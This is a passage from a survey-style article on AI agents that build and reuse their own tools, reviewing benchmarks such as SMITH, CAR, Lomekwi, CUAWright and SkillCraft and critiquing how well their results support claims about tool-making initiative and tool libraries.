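All the systems so far prompt a model that developers trained for other purposes. Another drawback of Cai and colleagues' system is that the model that makes the tools never uses them, so it isn't penalized for a confusing interface. Tam, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents*, trained one model to both make and use tools. Their method, SMITH, uses reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts, receives a score for each and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Their main experiment used Qwen3-4B, a small model by current standards.

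Half of the training consists of build tasks, in which the model sees four easy questions of one type, such as converting numbers from one base to another, with their answers. It must work out a general method and write a Python function with its schema. A recent copy of the model then uses the tool on 16 hard questions that the builder has not seen, so the builder gets little reward for a function that only fits the examples.

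The other half are use tasks, in which the model must answer a question and can see the schemas of the available tools, including two irrelevant ones, but not their code. If the model has written an ambiguous schema, it will struggle to use its own tool.

The main reward for building a tool is

*r* = *r*_format + *r*_eval

where *r*_format is 0.5 if the code and schema agree with each other, and *r*_eval is the fraction of the 16 questions that the copy answers correctly by calling the tool. A well-formed tool that leads to 12 correct answers therefore earns 0.5 + 0.75 = 1.25. Answers that the copy works out without the tool don't count, since otherwise the model could earn rewards for useless tools. A separate judge, also a language model, scores the quality of the code and schema from 0 to 1. Code with a syntax error scores −0.5 instead, and the judge's score halves if the code and schema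 disagree. In use tasks, a correct answer is worth up to 2 points, falling to 0.6 if the model takes all five of the turns it has, and a wrong answer is worth nothing.

Tam and colleagues trained the model on 13 types of puzzle and tested it on 10 others, where it scored 79.9%. The same model without this training scored 58.3% when it followed Cai and colleagues' method, and a model with about 30 billion parameters scored 74.1%. The best method without training was CRAFT, which builds a collection of tools and retrieves suitable ones. It scored 76.5% with the untrained 4B model, only 3.4 points below the trained model. ReTool, which learns to write code for each problem but produces no reusable tools, did best on the training types at 92.2% but dropped to 63.2% on the new ones.

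Training tool building and tool use together seems to help. When Tam and colleagues trained a model only to build tools, it scored 59.4% on the new types. Pairing it with a second model trained separately to use tools gave 58.9%, while the full method scored 78.3% in the same comparison. However, a different version of build-only training reached 68.8%, so part of the gap depends on details of the set-up.

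SMITH's tools also helped other models. With them, a 350-million-parameter model went from 11.6% to 42.9% on the new puzzle types. The 30-billion-parameter model scored 74.5% with SMITH's tools and 71.9% with its own. One model can therefore still make useful tools for another, even a larger one. It is uncertain whether this carries over to less tidy work, because all the training puzzles have exact answers and every tool is a single function.

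### Judging the whole collection

An agent that makes one good tool may still build a bad collection. It may write the same function several times under different names, or change something that other tools depend on. *EvolveTool-Bench* (Kaliyev and Maryanskyy, 2026) evaluates the collection the way software engineers would evaluate a growing codebase. It has nine sessions of 11 tasks each. Some tasks in a session need only the tools supplied at the start, and others need a new one. Later tasks require an earlier tool in a slightly different situation, or several tools in combination. One task repeats earlier work to check for regressions (changes that break something that used to work), and two use unusual inputs. Many tasks use file formats invented for the benchmark, so a model can't rely on code it remembers.

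They score each tool on correctness, handling of hostile inputs, generality and code quality. For the collection as a whole, a "library health" score averages six measures:

- how often the agent reuses a tool when it could
- how few tools duplicate one another
- the share of tools that reach a minimum quality
- the share of tools that the agent ever uses
- success at combining tools
- the absence of regressions

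Safety goes into a separate overall score. The results with Claude Sonnet 4 were as follows.

| System | Tasks completed | Tools made | Reuse | Library health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied tools only | 66.7% | 0 | 48.1% | 41.4% |
| EvoSkill (writes advice, not code) | 68.2% | 0 | 48.1% | 41.4% |
| One-shot code without testing | 67.7% | 3 | 48.1% | 38.3% |
| ARISE (tests and revises its tools) | 63.6% | 22 | 70.4% | 51.7% |

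ARISE built the healthiest collection of tools but completed the fewest tasks. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy reasonably conclude that task success alone hides differences in quality. But a sceptic could equally say that 22 new tools did not help with the tasks at hand, and that whether they help with later work is a separate question. ARISE's tools also scored low on quality, averaging 0.34 out of 1. Correctness was the weakest part of that score, because hidden tests revealed faults that the tools' own tests had missed.

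The ranking warrants caution because Kaliyev also created ARISE, the version of EvoSkill in the comparison is approximate, and there are no tests of statistical significance. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy base their claim that untested code is worse than no code on three tools and a difference of 3.1 points. They give no separate figures for safety or regressions, so it is unclear how often a new tool did something dangerous or broke an old one.

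### When tools are missing or fail

An agent might discover halfway through a task that it lacks a tool. *CAR* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), short for "Create And Replan", presents a system for this situation. A planner breaks a question into steps. If no existing tool suits a step, the planner can add a step that makes one. A coding model writes the tool, and the harness loads it immediately. If a step still fails after several retries, another component looks for the cause and the planner revises the rest of the plan.

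In one example, the task was to determine whether a circle's area, rounded up, is prime, given that its radius is the fourth-to-last digit of the 100th Fibonacci number. CAR wrote a Fibonacci function that called itself too many times and crashed. It then revised the plan, wrote a version that used a loop, and got the digit 5. The area was about 78.54, which rounds up to 79, and a second new tool confirmed that 79 is prime.

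To test the system, Wang and colleagues made ToolHop-Pro, a set of 995 questions with 622 tools. They separated tools that need outside information, such as a search engine, from tools that only calculate, such as a Fibonacci function. An agent can write the second kind itself, but it can't write its own source of outside information. One version of the test removes the calculating tools, and another makes them fail at random. The table gives the percentage of questions that Qwen3-Plus answered correctly with each method. Function calling means using the supplied tools in the ordinary way, and Plan-and-Solve writes a complete plan before acting.

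| Method | All tools | Tools missing | Tools failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling | 47.94 | 35.38 | 35.22 |
| ReAct | 39.70 | 42.31 | 40.10 |
| Plan-and-Solve | 46.33 | 45.03 | 46.23 |
| CAR | 54.57 | 53.87 | 52.86 |
| CAR without tool creation | 50.45 | 50.05 | 49.96 |

CAR lost less than one point when the tools disappeared, while plain function calling lost more than 12. Wang and colleagues attribute this to CAR's ability to make the tools it lacks, but CAR also lost less than one point without tool creation (last row), presumably because the model did most of the calculations in its own text. Tool creation added about four points even when every tool was present, so it clearly helps CAR, but ToolHop-Pro provides only weak evidence that it helps by replacing missing tools. With GPT-4o, CAR beat ReAct by about four points when tools were missing, and the two were level when tools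 failed.

CAR comes closer than the other systems to deciding for itself that it needs a tool, but its planner's instructions mention tool-making and its list of tools includes one for that purpose. In Tool-Genesis, ToolMaker's benchmark and SMITH's build tasks, the model is explicitly asked to make something. Cai and colleagues added a model that chose between using an existing tool and requesting a new one. It chose correctly about 96% of the time, but this was its only task. An agent could do well on all these tests and still look up cities one by one instead of building a tool when a user asks for a report on forty cities without mentioning tools.

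## Deciding to make a tool without being told

An agent that looks up forty cities one by one may still be able to write a program for the job. It may not have thought of it, or it may have decided that the program wasn't worth the effort. Someone who sees only the forty lookups can't tell which. The difference matters because the critic's complaint is about initiative, and an agent that considers making a tool and sensibly decides against it doesn't lack initiative. Judging an agent's choice therefore requires a way to work out when a tool is worth making.

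### When a tool pays for itself

Suppose a tool costs *b* to build, each use by hand costs *c*, and each use with the tool costs *u*. The costs could be in minutes, money, tokens or actions. Doing the job *n* times costs *cn* by hand and *b* + *un* with the tool. If *u* is less than *c*, building is cheaper when

*n* > *b* / (*c* − *u*)

Suppose `compare_with_average` takes 35 minutes to write and test, and comparing one city takes 8 minutes by hand or 1 minute with the tool. Then *b*/(*c* − *u*) is 35/7, or 5. Both methods take 40 minutes for five cities, and the tool saves time from the sixth city on. For forty cities, writing and using the tool takes 75 minutes, compared with 320 by hand.

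An agent rarely knows these numbers in advance. A user who asks about one city at a time gives no hint that 39 more will follow. Only future uses count, so an agent that thinks of the tool after 36 cities should do the last four by hand. The tool may also not work. If it works with probability *p*, and the agent otherwise goes back to working by hand, *n* must exceed *b*/(*p*(*c* − *u*)). If *p* is 0.5, the threshold in the example rises from five cities to ten.

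It is hard to say whether stronger models should build tools more often. A stronger model writes programs more efficiently and reliably, which lowers *b* and raises *p*. But it also does the task faster and more accurately without a tool, which lowers *c* and makes building one less worthwhile.

Keeping a tool for later tasks spreads its cost over more uses, as Lu, Xu and colleagues argue in *Webwright*, which describes a harness for web tasks that produces a reusable script. The average cost with GPT-5.4 was $2.37 per task. The researchers add that someone has to check old scripts before reuse and repair or retire those that no longer work, so *b* is not always a one-off cost.

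### A game with an optional tool

Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues built Lomekwi to test whether agents make a tool that nobody has mentioned. It is a fuller version of the game with locked doors and a machine that produces keys. The agent makes the machine from shards, which come in *T* types. Each time it examines a door, it gets one shard and a random key. Every move except picking things up counts as one action. Only one pair of shard types makes the machine, and other pairs do nothing. The correct pair changes from game to game.

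The opening message gives the agent the goal of opening every door in as few actions as possible and lists the actions available, including combining two objects. It doesn't mention a machine. The list is a hint that combining objects might be useful, but the agent has to work out the rest.

An agent can win with the machine or without it, so its success rate *S* is the sum of two probabilities:

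*S* = Pr(win and build) + Pr(win and don't build)

To win with the machine, the agent must first hold the right shards, then build the machine, and then open all the doors in time. Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues give each of these a name:

- curiosity, *C* = Pr(hold the right shards)
- recognition, *R* = Pr(build, given that it holds them)
- efficiency, *E* = Pr(win, given that it builds)

Since an agent can't build without holding the shards, *C* × *R* is the probability that it builds, and *C* × *R* × *E* is the probability that it builds and wins. They call the other route grinding and write *G* for the probability of winning that way, which gives

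*S* = *CRE* + *G*

An agent might hold the right shards in 90 games out of 100, build the machine in 45 of them and win 36 of those 45. If it also wins 20 games by grinding, its success rate is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.2, or 56%. Another agent might also hold the shards in 90 games but build in only 18. If it wins all 18 and another 60 by grinding, its success rate is 78%, although its recognition is only 0.2, compared with 0.5 for the first agent. An agent that seldom builds has more games left to win by grinding, so a benchmark that reports only *S* would not show how differently the two agents play.

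The name "recognition" is slightly misleading, because *R* measures what the agent did, not what it noticed. An agent that suspects the shards might combine but decides not to try gets the same score as one that never thinks of it.

### Was building the better choice?

The game limits the player to 1.2 times the number of actions that grinding takes on average, rounded down. With ten doors, grinding takes about 29.3 examinations to find the keys and 10 actions to open the doors, so the limit is 47 actions (1.2 × 39.3 ≈ 47.2).

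A grinding agent must save ten of those actions for opening doors, which leaves 37 for finding keys. Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues calculate that it finds all ten keys in time in 80.9% of games. Building is safer. With four types of shard, an agent could try all six possible pairs, spend two actions on every door and still have 21 examinations for finding the shards, which is enough 99.1% of the time.

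They ran games with 9, 10 or 11 doors and 2, 3 or 4 types of shard. In an appendix, they estimate the length of the building route by adding the actions needed to collect one shard of each type, those needed to find the right pair, and two per door. The table shows the average number of actions their formulas give for each setting.

| Doors | Grinding | Building, 2 types | Building, 3 types | Building, 4 types |
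|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 34.5 | 22.0 | 25.5 | 29.8 |
| 10 | 39.3 | 24.0 | 27.5 | 31.8 |
| 11 | 44.2 | 26.0 | 29.5 | 33.8 |

Building takes about 5 to 18 fewer actions than grinding in all nine settings. The true advantage is larger, because this estimate leaves out the keys an agent picks up while looking for shards. An agent that won these games by grinding therefore usually took more actions than necessary, even though its instructions were to use as few as possible.

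But these figures are for an agent that knows a machine exists. An agent that doesn't know must decide whether to use actions on an experiment that may not help. With two types of shard there is only one pair to try, so the experiment takes one action and could save about fifteen. With four types there may be six pairs, and trying them all would use most of the spare actions in a budget of 47. Refusing to experiment is therefore a clear mistake with two types but more defensible with four. Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues average the results from all nine settings, which mixes the two situations.

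### Larger models won more and sometimes built less

Each model played 180 games, 20 in each setting. Larger models generally won more often, but they didn't always build the machine more often. Claude Opus 4.8 built it less often than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and the 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 built it less often than the 4-billion-parameter version. The larger models were generally at least as good at collecting the shards and at winning once they had the machine, but these two recognized the chance to build it less often.

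Klein-Seetharaman had found a similar pattern in a pilot with eight doors and eight games per model.

| Model | Games in which it built | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| GPT-5 | 6 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

The gap between Haiku and Opus is three games, which could easily be chance. The pilot is more useful for showing that building the machine often does not mean playing well. Gemini 2.5 Pro built it most often but tied for the fewest wins. Every model that built the machine then used it, but between 22% and 43% of the models' actions made no progress, such as combining shards that did nothing or reopening a door.

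Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues also tried a game in which building the machine takes two stages: combining the right shards into larger parts, then combining two of those parts. Sonnet and Opus were much less likely than Haiku to make the first combination, but once they had, they were about as likely to finish. That suggests the larger models tended not to start experimenting, rather than starting and getting lost in the longer construction. The researchers point out, though, that the models may already have been inclined to build in the games where they made the first part.

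Recognition doesn't fall consistently as models grow. Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues left four models out of their graphs because those models built tools so rarely that their efficiency was almost impossible to measure. One was Qwen3.5 2B, the smallest in its family, and another was Qwen2.5 72B, the largest model of known size in the study. Among the Qwen3.5 models, the 2B rarely built tools, the 4B built them more often, and the 27B built them less often than the 4B. Anthropic doesn't publish the sizes of the Claude models, and the three in the study come from different releases, so something other than size could explain the differences between them.

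The names of the objects also greatly affected how often Claude Opus won. It played 40 games with each of three kinds of arbitrary label. With single letters, it won 26. With made-up words such as "mifkand", it won 24 but invented a fantasy story around them, including a hint about fusing three objects. With random strings such as "5GOSZE6r", it lost track of what it was holding and won none. A model that loses track of objects in this way will seem to lack the initiative to combine them. The researchers used single letters for the main results.

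### Long division with unlabelled tools

To study recognition separately, Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues gave models a long division problem and a set of 4 to 20 tools with names such as `tool_k`. The number being divided had 8 to 16 digits. The tools took no input and all had the same description, which said that calling them might or might not help. In principle, one tool would return the answer and the rest would return nothing.

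Every tool always returned "no result". The researchers treated each tool in turn as the one that would have worked, and checked whether the model had called it before answering. The recognition score is therefore the share of tools the model tried, so a model that called 3 of 12 tools scored 0.25.

They ran each model 180 times with a neutral prompt. In a separate condition, they told the model that exactly one of the tools could solve the problem, but not which one. These are the results for Qwen3.5.

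| Model | Tool calls per problem, neutral prompt | Recognition, neutral prompt | Recognition with the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 3.1 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| 4B | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| 9B | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| 27B | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.60 |

With the neutral prompt, recognition fell steadily as the models grew. But the 27B model succeeded 88% of the time, counting the cases in which it would have found the right tool, compared with 46% for the 2B model. The hint raised the 27B model's recognition from 0.02 to 0.60 and its average number of tool calls from 0.2 to 5.6, so it was evidently able to search through the tools but had not been doing so.

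Ignoring the tools looks sensible for the 27B model under the test's conditions. It solved 157 of the 180 problems by hand, so a tool could have helped with at most 23. Its instructions were to act efficiently because of a strict token budget, and it had no reason to think that any of the tools did division. Each run contained only one problem (*n* = 1), so effort spent searching couldn't save work on later ones. If the model did try a tool, it got "no result", which was a reason to stop. Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues argue that working by hand is short-sighted, because problems eventually become too hard to solve without a reusable procedure. That is true of a long series of problems, which this test didn't include.

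Other models' failure to look for a tool is harder to justify. Qwen3 32B solved none of its 180 problems by hand, yet its recognition with the neutral prompt was only 0.06. The hint raised it to 0.85, so this model was also able to search. Qwen3.5 9B called no tools in 80 of its 180 runs with the hint, although it had just been told that one of them would solve the problem. Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues suggest that models of middling ability are overconfident. In their account, small models try the tools because they can't do the division, the largest ones try them as a low-effort safeguard once they know that one works, and those in between trust their own arithmetic too much. They base this on counts of tool calls and sample transcripts, and acknowledge that they haven't tested it by changing how confident a model is.

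Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 also ran with thinking switched off, so they did not write out extended reasoning before acting. Such reasoning helps with long division on numbers of this size. With thinking on, the models might have solved more problems by hand and tried even fewer tools, or they might have turned to tools sooner. Agents in current products generally reason at length, so the test may not predict their behaviour.

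An earlier study, *Steering Large Language Models between Code Execution and Textual Reasoning* (2024), gives some support to the idea of overconfidence. It found that GPT-3.5 sometimes beat the larger GPT-4o when both could run code, for instance at multiplying numbers, and linked this to how confident each model was in working the answer out in text. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reported that a simple statistical test on a model's internal activity can reveal whether it needs a tool, even when the model then fails to call one. Using the test result to write the start of the model's response balanced accuracy and efficiency better than instructions did.

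All three experiments are about calling a tool that somebody else has made. Only the door game requires the agent to make one, and the tool's design is fixed in advance. The experiments show that an agent can be able to do something without doing it on its own initiative, but they don't show how often agents design tools for themselves in ordinary work.

### Unrequested tools in desktop work

The best evidence on whether agents decide to make tools without being told comes from CUAWright, a harness in which an agent acts only through terminal commands. Lu and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol on 105 tasks from OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of long jobs on a desktop computer, and counted the programs it saved. It saved at least one program in 89 of the tasks (85%). It saved 776 in total and ran 192 of them, about a quarter, more than once. The programs variously extracted information, operated an application's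 buttons and menus, edited documents and checked results. Lu and colleagues also tested the harness on websites and computer-aided design, but they give these counts only for the desktop tasks.

A program can save more work than it takes to write even if it runs only once, so the three quarters of the programs that seem wasted may not have been. In one task, the user needed information about medical visits in 2024 from the files on a desktop. The agent wrote a small program that arranged 13 images on one sheet, each with its file name, and then read them all at once. In the break-even rule, *n* is the number of images here, not the number of runs.

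Agents write other programs only to answer a question. Monperrus (2026), in *Knowledge as Code*, calls these probes, such as a short program that sends a request to a messaging service to see what the response looks like. In a collection of 29,260 agent runs, probes made up about a quarter of the lines of code that agents wrote. An agent is unlikely to run most of them again.

The figure of 192 could also be too high. It includes any file that appeared in at least two separate commands, so a program that crashed and then ran properly after a repair would count as reused. The counts also can't be used to calculate how often GPT-5.6 Sol recognized that a tool was worth making, because nobody has worked out in how many of the 105 tasks that was true. The model may have missed good opportunities or written programs it didn't need.

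It is only partly clear how far the instructions invited this behaviour. The tasks were things like filing an expense claim, not writing software. But Lu and colleagues do not publish the prompt that the agent normally received, so an outsider can't rule out that it encouraged the agent to save scripts. Their earlier harness, Webwright, did require an agent to run a final script in a fresh folder before it could declare a task finished.

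The design of CUAWright also pushes an agent towards writing programs. In the door game, an agent can ignore the machine and keep examining doors. In CUAWright, the agent has to write code even to click a button, and saving that code for later takes little extra effort. Doing so shows some initiative, but it is a much smaller step than deciding to use the machine in the door game. Still, the agent chose which programs to write, when to write them and which to run again, which is strong evidence against the claim that agents make tools only when a user asks for them.

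### What happened without the file system

Lu and colleagues also tested how much the agent depended on its files. When they told it not to use commands to create or change files, its average score, which includes partial credit, fell from 67.9% to 55.5%. The share of tasks it fully completed fell from 27.6% to 15.5%.

The drop doesn't measure only the value of homemade tools, because the restriction took away much more. The agent could no longer keep notes, which matters in tasks that run to a hundred steps or so. It also had to edit the user's documents through the application's windows, with a simulated mouse and keyboard, instead of changing the files directly. Many of the tasks consist of changing documents, so this alone could account for much of the drop. But the agent could still run a program without saving it, so it kept some of the benefit of writing code.

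A more informative experiment would let the agent edit documents and keep notes, but would delete each program after its first run. Any drop in the score would then come from being unable to reuse programs.

### Writing the same script again

Agents that fix software often write a script, throw it away and then write almost the same one again. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents*, looked for this in 1,200 runs on 300 real programming problems. They compared each script of at least five lines with earlier ones in the same run, and counted it as a near-duplicate if the lines it shared with an earlier script made up at least 60% of the distinct lines in the two combined.

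In one run, the agent wrote four similar test scripts that shared 21 lines, which made up 7.1% of the task's cost. How often agents wrote such near-duplicates, and how much they cost, depended heavily on the harness. Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced them in 20.7% of tasks in Claude Code, where they accounted for 1.0% of the cost. In Mini-SWE-Agent, a simple harness that provides only a shell, the same model produced them in 51.3% of tasks, and they accounted for 9.6% of the cost. Two other models in Mini-SWE-Agent produced them in 57.7% and 68.0% of tasks.

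Between 40% and 49% of the near-duplicates came immediately after the script they resembled, when the agent rewrote the whole script to change a line or two. This may have been reasonable, because editing a file through a shell is error-prone and gives little feedback. The agent has less reason to rewrite a suitable script that it saved many steps earlier. Hu and colleagues suggest that saved files become less prominent to the agent as the record of its actions grows.

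Claude Code's developers also discourage saved scripts, with a built-in instruction to "NEVER create files unless they're absolutely necessary". Hu and colleagues think this is why most of the near-duplicates in Claude Code were throwaway commands, while Mini-SWE-Agent also produced near-duplicate files. The instruction presumably keeps users' projects tidy, but it means that a comparison of how many tools Claude Code and CUAWright save would reflect their instructions as much as their models.

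### What a reminder changes

Since instructions can suppress tool-making, they can presumably also encourage it. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Live-SWE-agent* by adding two sets of instructions to Mini-SWE-Agent. The opening prompt explained how to make a tool, with examples, and said that tools could serve any purpose and didn't need to be general. After every step, a short message asked the agent to review its work and decide whether to make a tool. They tested each version on the same 50 programming problems with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

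| Version | Problems solved | Tools made per problem |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of tools | 62% | 0 |
| Opening prompt only | 64% | 2.92 |
| Opening prompt and reminders | 76% | 3.28 |

With the opening prompt alone, the agent made nearly three tools per problem but solved only one more of the 50 problems than the original. With the reminders, it made only slightly more tools but solved seven more problems than the original. Xia and colleagues think that the reminders led it to make tools better suited to each problem. In one case, the agent wrote a program to display library records stored in a specialised format, which it was unlikely to know it needed before looking at the files. The reminders could also have helped simply by making the agent stop and reflect after every step. The study didn't test reminders that left out any mention of tools, which would have separated the two explanations.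 On the full set of 500 problems, the gain with the same model was smaller, from 70.6% to 75.4%.

The zero in the table may mean only that Xia and colleagues did not count tools in the version without any mention of tools. They define a tool as a script that can run in the agent's environment. Hu and colleagues found that Mini-SWE-Agent wrote and saved test and editing scripts without these additions, although with a later Claude model, and such scripts would seem to fit that definition.

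On the same 50 problems, encouragement raised GPT-5's score from 60% to 68% but lowered that of GPT-5-Nano, a much smaller model, from 44% to 14%. GPT-5-Nano misunderstood what the tools were for and often got stuck in a loop. Its chance of producing a working tool was so low that, by the break-even rule, the attempt was almost never justified, however often the tool would be used. It would have done better to keep using the shell.

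## Whether keeping created tools helps later

An agent that has written `compare_with_average` could save it and run it a month later for another user. If it saved every good tool, it should gradually write less code, make fewer mistakes and finish more tasks, even though the model hasn't changed. Many papers on tool creation report such an improvement and attribute it to the library of saved tools. That explanation is hard to test, because an agent with a library usually differs from one without in several other ways.

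### How a tool library works

UCT, the system that Shen and colleagues built, saves each tool as a package with its code, instructions for calling it, a list of the other software it needs and its test results. The description matters as much as the code, because the agent chooses tools by their descriptions. If a user asks whether Lyon is unusually hot today, the agent has to work out that `compare_with_average` would help. If the description says only "processes weather data", the agent may overlook the tool and write it again.

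An agent can look through a small library by listing every tool in it. *SkillCraft* (Chen, Gai et al., 2026) gave agents four operations: save a tool, list the saved tools, fetch a tool's code, and run a tool. A larger library needs a search. One common method turns each tool's description into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The harness then retrieves the tools whose numbers are closest to those of the request.

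A library of created tools also needs merging and pruning. *From Atomic Actions to Standard Operating Procedures* (Ding, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents EvoSOP, which searches records of past tasks for recurring sequences of actions and turns them into tools. In one run, it made two tools for ordering food in slightly different ways, then wrote a more general tool that covered both. It kept all three until the agent had tried them on the training tasks, because a merged tool can be less reliable than the tools it replaces. Another model then reviewed how each tool had performed, and the system deleted those that failed, did harm or were rarely useful.

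Deleting tools helps because each tool's description takes up room in the context and gives the model another chance to choose the wrong tool. Ding and colleagues found that the success rate fell more when they switched off the reviewing step than when they switched off merging. Merging and deleting tools raised UCT's average accuracy from 77.3% to 83.2%. UCT does this between tasks so that users don't have to wait. Maintaining a library this way therefore seems to improve it, but a maintained library could still be no better than having none.

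### Making a tool and then deleting it

Suppose an agent with a library of saved tools completes 70% of its tasks and an agent without one completes 60%. The saved tools might explain the difference, but so might the work of making them. To make a tool, an agent has to define the problem, run code and read the errors, which could help with the current task even if the agent never uses the tool again. The two agents probably have different instructions too.

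In *Tool-Creating LLM Agents Gain Little from Keeping Their Tools*, Suppa and Kopčan (2026) separated the effect of keeping tools from the effect of creating them. They used a create-and-discard ablation, which removes one component of a system, in this case tool storage, to measure what it contributes. Both versions of the agent create tools, but one keeps them for later tasks and the other discards them. If the two are otherwise the same, any difference between their scores comes from keeping the tools.

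The study used 148 programming tasks from BigCodeBench-Hard and 50 tasks from τ²-airline, in which an agent handles requests from airline customers. It covered four models and several ways of retrieving tools, including embeddings and a method that accounts for dependencies between tools. This gave ten comparisons between keeping created tools and discarding them. Keeping them produced a median gain of 0.4 percentage points but a mean loss of 0.4 points. Individual results ranged from a loss of 9.5 points to a gain of 6.0, and none of the comparisons tested for statistical significance showed a reliable difference.

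Suppa and Kopčan also found that most of an apparent benefit of tool creation can come from other changes. On τ²-airline, the agent that made and discarded tools scored 18 points higher than the same model working directly. Moving the model into the agent's harness, without tool creation, accounted for 10 points. A simple instruction to use its tools added 6, and tool creation added the other 2. Comparing only the plain model with the finished system would have made all 18 points look like a benefit of tool creation.

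These results make large gains from keeping tools unlikely on tasks like these, but a small benefit is still possible. In a single run of 50 tasks, each task counts for two percentage points, so a real gain of three or four points would be hard to distinguish from chance.

### Trying again with the same budget

An agent can keep more than tools. In harness evolution, a model studies records of earlier attempts and revises the harness, including its instructions, memory and tools, before the next round. This takes many attempts, and extra attempts raise the chance of success even if the harness stays the same. An agent with a 50% chance of success on each independent attempt has a 97% chance (1 − 0.5⁵) of succeeding at least once in five.

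*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu et al., 2026) therefore gave every method the same number of attempts. It used Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 terminal tasks such as compiling software and recovering a damaged database, and started from a harness that provided only bash. The table gives the average percentage of tasks solved by Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini with five attempts. The middle column shows results when the agents had no tests to check whether an attempt had worked. The last column shows results with tests, counting a task as solved if any attempt passed.

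| Method | Without tests | With tests |
|---|---|---|
| Five separate attempts | 72.3 | 82.0 |
| Five attempts, each building on the last | 69.3 | 87.1 |
| Revising one harness for all tasks | 67.4 | 79.0 |
| Revising the harness separately for each task | 71.8 | 85.6 |

When there were no tests, revising one harness for all tasks did slightly worse than a single attempt with the original harness, which solved 68.2% of tasks. With ten attempts and tests, Opus 4.6 did best when it revised the harness for each task, solving 94.4%, compared with 93.1% when it built on its last attempt. Wang and colleagues consider this gap within the normal variation between runs.

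Wang and colleagues ran the most direct check on whether improvements carry over, using separate tasks for learning and testing. They let the system revise the harness on 45 tasks, used 10 more to choose the best version, and tested it on the remaining 34. The average score was 63.2% both before and after. They also found that most revisions made for individual tasks recorded fixes rather than general strategies. One, for example, recorded which version of the program Coq to install for a particular job, which is of little use for other tasks.

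This is only indirect evidence about tool libraries, because many of the revisions changed instructions and notes rather than tools. But it shows that an agent can learn a lot from one task, none of which helps with the next.

### Tools in unfamiliar games

Wang and colleagues got a very different result on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of games whose rules the player must work out. Agents score higher by completing levels in fewer moves. Each agent played 25 public games, with up to 2,000 moves per game. With a fixed harness, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 and GPT-5.6 Terra scored 21.1. When the agents could revise the harness as they played, their scores rose about 80%, to 77.5 and 38.2.

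Part of this improvement came from keeping notes. With notes alone, Opus scored 59.3 and Terra 25.9. The rest came after Wang and colleagues also let the agents write tools, longer guides called skills, and rules that run automatically. The agents rarely wrote automatic rules and wrote only about four skills per game. Opus wrote about 11 tools per game and ran them 132 times, while Terra wrote about 20 and ran them 197 times.

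These counts don't show that the agents would have made tools without encouragement, because the harness provided one command for writing a tool and another for running it. They also seem to include rewrites. In one game, Terra used the writing command 52 times but produced only 17 different tools.

The tools helped in that game because the player has to match symbols, and Terra misread their shapes. When it could only keep notes, it spent 1,320 moves trying different combinations on the second level without solving it. When it could write tools, it made one that read each symbol exactly from the screen and another that checked whether two symbols matched after rotation or reflection. It then finished all six levels in 256 moves.

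The scoring method favours tools, however, because only moves in the game count towards the limit, and an agent can run a long search in its own code without making any. Wang and colleagues also tested five games and simulations from another benchmark, EdgeBench, with a 12-hour limit that included time spent revising the harness. The improvements were much smaller, at 13.3% for Opus 4.8 and 8.5% for GPT-5.4, and most of the revisions were to the agents' notes.

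The agents also kept their ARC-AGI-3 tools only within a single game, so the result doesn't show whether tools from one game help with another. Even within a game, they often wrote new tools for each level. Terra's symbol tools included `level2_status`, `level3_status` and `level4_status`, and in a sliding-tile game Opus wrote a new solver for most levels. The earlier programs may have made the later ones easier to write. Repeating the experiment with all the tools deleted after each level would show how much that mattered.

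### Results in favour of a library

SkillCraft gives some of the strongest evidence for keeping tools. Chen and colleagues wrote 126 tasks that repeat the same work for several items, such as analysing three to five software projects. In the basic version, agents could only call the supplied tools. In the other, they could also write a program that combined several calls, save it and run it on other items. The harness rejected programs with syntax errors or mostly empty output.

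| Model | Solved without saved tools | Solved with saved tools | Change in tokens | Uses per saved tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 109 | 114 | −79% | 3.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 119 | 121 | −71% | 3.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 108 | 116 | −54% | 3.9 |
| GLM-4.7 | 91 | 108 | −39% | 3.7 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 117 | 119 | −11% | 3.2 |

Every model solved more tasks and used fewer tokens with saved tools. But the basic agent couldn't write programs, so the comparison mixes the benefit of keeping tools with that of writing code. An agent that wrote one loop to handle all five projects and then deleted it might have used nearly as few tokens.

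The number of uses per tool supports the same conclusion. Half of the tasks involve three items, a third involve four and the rest involve five, for an average of about 3.7. The eight models that Chen and colleagues tested also used each tool 3.7 times on average. We would expect this if agents mostly used each tool once per item within a single task, in which case they would not need to keep it afterwards.

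Chen and colleagues tested transfer between tasks by giving agents tools from easier tasks of the same type. Gemini's success on the 21 hard tasks rose from 76% to 90%. However, 76% was also its score with no saved tools, and it solved 17 of 19 hard tasks (89%) when it made its own tools in the main experiment, so the tools from easier tasks may have added very little. Claude's success rose from 95% to 100%, a difference of one task, and it used 19% fewer tokens. With tools from hard tasks, it used 76% fewer. Chen and colleagues say in one place that these were different tasks of the same type, but SkillCraft has only one hard task of each type, so Claude was probably repeating tasks it already had tools for.

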